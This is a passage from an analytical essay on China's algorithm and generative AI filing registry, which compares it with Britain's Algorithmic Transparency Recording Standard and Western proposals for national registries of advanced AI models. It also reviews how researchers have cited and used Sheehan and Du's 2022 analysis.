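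On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the algorithm registry that Sheehan and Du had studied, along with a separate filing system for blockchain services. It replaced both with a single filing system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis, blockchain "and other" new technologies and applications, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The announcement concerns the website and introduces no new duties, so companies still file under the same regulations. The open-ended list suggests that the CAC could add new technologies without building another registry.

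The public can search the new system by company, filing name or filing number, as the technology news site IT Home (2026) noted. Previously, the CAC released algorithm filings in batches as Word documents, which anyone who wanted to analyse them had to download and combine by hand. The change makes entries easier to find, but the announcement includes no commitment to add more detail to them.

The demands on companies grew, as Sheehan and Du had expected, but the strictest ones came from outside the registry. The power to hold back a model developed in a parallel procedure, which replaced a stopgap based on a security assessment older than the registry. The registry therefore contributed less to the change than Sheehan and Du's image of scaffolding suggests. The CAC also eased some demands, making the final generative AI measures more lenient than the draft and giving applications built on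 filed models a simpler procedure.

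## How have Western researchers used the analysis?

At least two later works cite Sheehan and Du's December 2022 article directly, but neither uses much of it. Pi and colleagues cite it in their comparison of China's registry with a British one. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites it once, in a proposal for national registries of advanced AI models. The idea of the registry as scaffolding has spread further, mostly through Sheehan's 2023 paper. Other researchers have studied the same registry without mentioning the article, so their work is not evidence of its influence. No government is known to have cited the article when making policy.

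### The comparison with Britain

Most earlier research treated algorithm registers as tools for transparency and asked whether they provide it. Pi and colleagues asked what else a register can do, depending on its design. They read seventeen official documents from China, including the user manual, and nine from the UK. They compared the two systems on their aims, legal basis, scope, required information, and rules for publishing and updating entries. They also analysed the published entries, but did not interview officials or companies.

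The British register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers tools used by government bodies, not private companies. A tool belongs in it if it deals with the public directly or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. Each body writes its own records and nobody outside verifies them. A department that fails to publish a record can still use the tool. The standard became mandatory for central government in February 2024, and the number of records rose from fewer than ten in 2022 to about eighty in 2025.

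Pi and colleagues contrast this self-declared disclosure with approval before launch in China, though that label suits large-model filing better than ordinary algorithm filing.

British records give the public much more information. In 2022, the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published a record for a tool that would help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. It lists the data sources and 46 risk factors. The forces also promised in the record to add an impact assessment before the tool went into use, but by 2025 they had neither done so nor updated their plans. Pi and colleagues learned from another source that the tool was by then on hold. Chinese companies have ten working days to report changes to a filing, but the public sees only a summary.

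### "Futile"

In their review of earlier research, Pi and colleagues write that register entries are often too general for people or regulators to challenge an algorithm's decisions. Citing the 2022 article, they add that some critics even call these initiatives "futile".

Sheehan and Du did find almost no meaningful detail in the public entries, but the word "futile" comes from their closing comparison with China's early controls on the internet and social media. They report that people often called those controls futile, but they disagree, arguing that the government succeeded. They end by wondering whether it can do the same with algorithms.

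Someone who knew the article only from this citation would think Sheehan and Du had dismissed the registry. The mistake has little effect on the comparison, since Pi and colleagues take no position on whether registers are effective. It is odd, though, because one of their main conclusions is close to what Sheehan and Du actually argued.

### From scaffolding to infrastructure

That conclusion is that a register can be the base for later regulation. In 2022, this idea covered only further demands for disclosure. A year later, Sheehan applied it to whole regulations. He thought drafters could reuse the registry for each new technology, while officials gained experience useful for a future national AI law. He also thought foreign governments could learn from the structure of China's rules even if they disagreed with the content. The same disclosure requirement might support censorship in one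 country and democratic oversight of automated decisions in another.

Pi and colleagues take the term from Sheehan's 2023 paper and use it to describe one of the general functions of registers, which they call "expandable regulatory infrastructure". They add that in 2025 Chinese regulators built requirements for labelling AI-generated content into the registration process, and that in December of that year a draft regulation on AI services that imitate human interaction again included a duty to register. Like the earlier extensions, these examples show that the registry is easy to reuse, but they don't show that officials learned from the filings.

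They found much less expansion in Britain, where the register's scope and questions have stayed largely the same. They suggest that the government could extend it to other sectors, or link it to reports of AI incidents so that investigators could trace a harm to a particular system. This researchers' proposal is the closest the idea has come to a recommendation for a Western government.

### A map of China's AI industry

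Sheehan and Du had only thirty public entries, and judged them by how much each revealed about its algorithm. They did not foresee how useful thousands of uninformative entries would be together. Even a vague entry names a company, a product and a purpose. Pi and colleagues found that the 5,822 entries of November 2025 came from 3,787 entities, roughly three-quarters of which had registered only one algorithm. The start-up DeepSeek first appeared in the registry in a batch published in June 2024, before its model surprised foreign observers in January 2025.

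In 2022, Kendra Schaefer found it remarkable that the list was public. She later used it to survey the industry in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. She combined 3,234 deep synthesis records with 505 from the separate list of generative AI services, for a total of 3,739 tools by April 2025. She added details that the CAC does not publish, such as each tool's industry and whether its owner had ties to the state. About 22 percent had some state connection, in some cases only a small shareholding. Among tools designed for a specific industry, those for education and healthcare were the most common. Schaefer used DeepSeek's model to assign the industries and checked a sample of 500, so these figures are approximate.

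Her ranking of companies looks very different from the one that Pi and colleagues published a year later:

| Company | Trivium China, April 2025 | Pi and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (with Ant) | 66 | Not in the top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |

The counts probably differ mainly because the studies treat subsidiaries differently. Schaefer credits subsidiaries' filings to the parent company, so Alibaba's total includes tools from its logistics company Cainiao, the workplace app DingTalk and Ele.me. Pi and colleagues rank the registered entities, so filings under those other names would not count towards Alibaba. A single entity needed 14 filings to reach fifth place in their ranking. The dates of the counts do not explain the difference, because the registry was growing and Tencent's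 figure is lower in the later count.

The studies also cover different records. Schaefer counted only generative tools but drew on two lists, while Pi and colleagues included recommendation algorithms. Pi and colleagues give no figure for Alibaba, so the two rankings can't be reconciled exactly. Schaefer's count is more useful for comparing corporate groups. Neither count measures innovation. DeepSeek has only two or three entries, while the games company NetEase had 37 in Schaefer's count, largely because it has many apps.

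In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and challenged the idea that Beijing is directing a unified national race in AI. Qian found that private companies dominated both the development and deployment of models. Leading developers were working on varied commercial products, such as shopping tools and virtual livestream hosts, and were not all pursuing the same kind of large language model. Five provinces accounted for more than 80 percent of the activity. Schaefer had found nearly the same concentration, but Qian's data set builds partly on Schaefer's, so the two findings are not independent.

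The registry is better evidence for the variety of commercial AI in China than for the absence of central direction. It covers services offered to the public in China. As Qian acknowledges, it leaves out systems that companies use internally, non-public research such as military work, and overseas operations. A state programme that produced no public service would therefore not appear in it.

Progress in the models themselves is also hard to see. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry because developers rarely file again for a new version. New entries typically appear two to five months after a company applies. Local subsidies for filing distort the counts further. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Qian warns against treating the number of local models as a measure of innovation.

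Similar problems affect registers of governments' own AI. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) concludes that such registers do not directly reflect how governments use AI. Their contents depend on which systems the rules cover, what the form can record and whether agencies fill it in. The paper cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had mandatory registers of those uses.

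### Proposals for Western registries

Two days after Sheehan's 2023 paper, Carnegie published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which proposed registries in the United States and elsewhere. These would start with models slightly more capable than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, training and known capabilities, and using an unregistered model would be illegal. The article compares this plan with the EU's draft AI Act, which would have put details of models in a public database. It does not mention China's registry, although Carnegie had published Sheehan and Du's analysis seven months earlier and Cuéllar was Carnegie's president.

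McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, developed the proposal in 2024 and did discuss China. They cite Sheehan and Du only to show that a registry can operate nationally. Their summary of what Chinese companies must report includes the provider's name, the field of application and the self-assessment, but omits the questions about training data that Sheehan and Du had found in the manual. The registry was built for recommendation algorithms and opened before ChatGPT's release, but they cite Sheehan's 2023 paper and describe it as designed primarily to manage the effects of generative AI on public opinion.

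They conclude that the registration schemes in China, the EU and the United States do not give governments enough information about the capabilities, architecture, computing power and security of the most advanced models. The claim about architecture is doubtful for China, because Pi and colleagues list architecture among the details in an ordinary filing.

Like China's registry, the proposed one would keep most of each entry confidential. McKernon and colleagues justify this with examples such as registers of drugs, chemicals and nuclear material, so there is no reason to think they took the idea from China. Other parts of the design are quite different. Registration would depend on how advanced a model is, not on its power to sway opinion, and would have to happen before deployment. Fines would be a share of annual turnover, not fixed sums as in China's recommendation rules. Business customers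 would also have to check that a model is registered. Some Chinese app stores already do something similar when they ask for a filing number, but McKernon and colleagues cite as precedents the checks that banks make on customers and employers make on workers.

They reject licensing and mandatory safety standards as part of the registry. They argue that AI safety tests are still too immature for governments to enforce with confidence, and that early requirements would slow the release of models. Their position would rule out anything like large-model filing, though they do not present it as a lesson from China.

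One worry is that a light registry will lead to heavier regulation. McKernon and colleagues say their registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive rules, but they also say it could later make licensing, audits and mandatory off-switches possible. China began requiring tests before launch within about a year and a half of introducing its first filing duty. Those tests came through a separate procedure, but they suggest that a promise to keep registration light may not last once officials become worried about a new technology.

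Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, still wants confidential disclosure without required standards. Hadfield argues that governments can't regulate what they can't see, and that a registry would help them build the expertise to decide what rules they need. A government could also quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration if customers had to verify the model's status, perhaps each time their software called it.

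Hadfield discusses the Qin dynasty's introduction of legal surnames in the main text, but mentions China's current registries for algorithms and chatbots only in a footnote. This leaves out the most relevant test of the claim about expertise. Sheehan and Du had asked whether Chinese officials could understand confidential filings well enough to use them, and a Western registry would face the same problem.

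Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than individual models. China's records miss most new versions of a model, which illustrates one difficulty with registering models. To address this, McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers register related models as a family and requiring them to review their entries twice a year.
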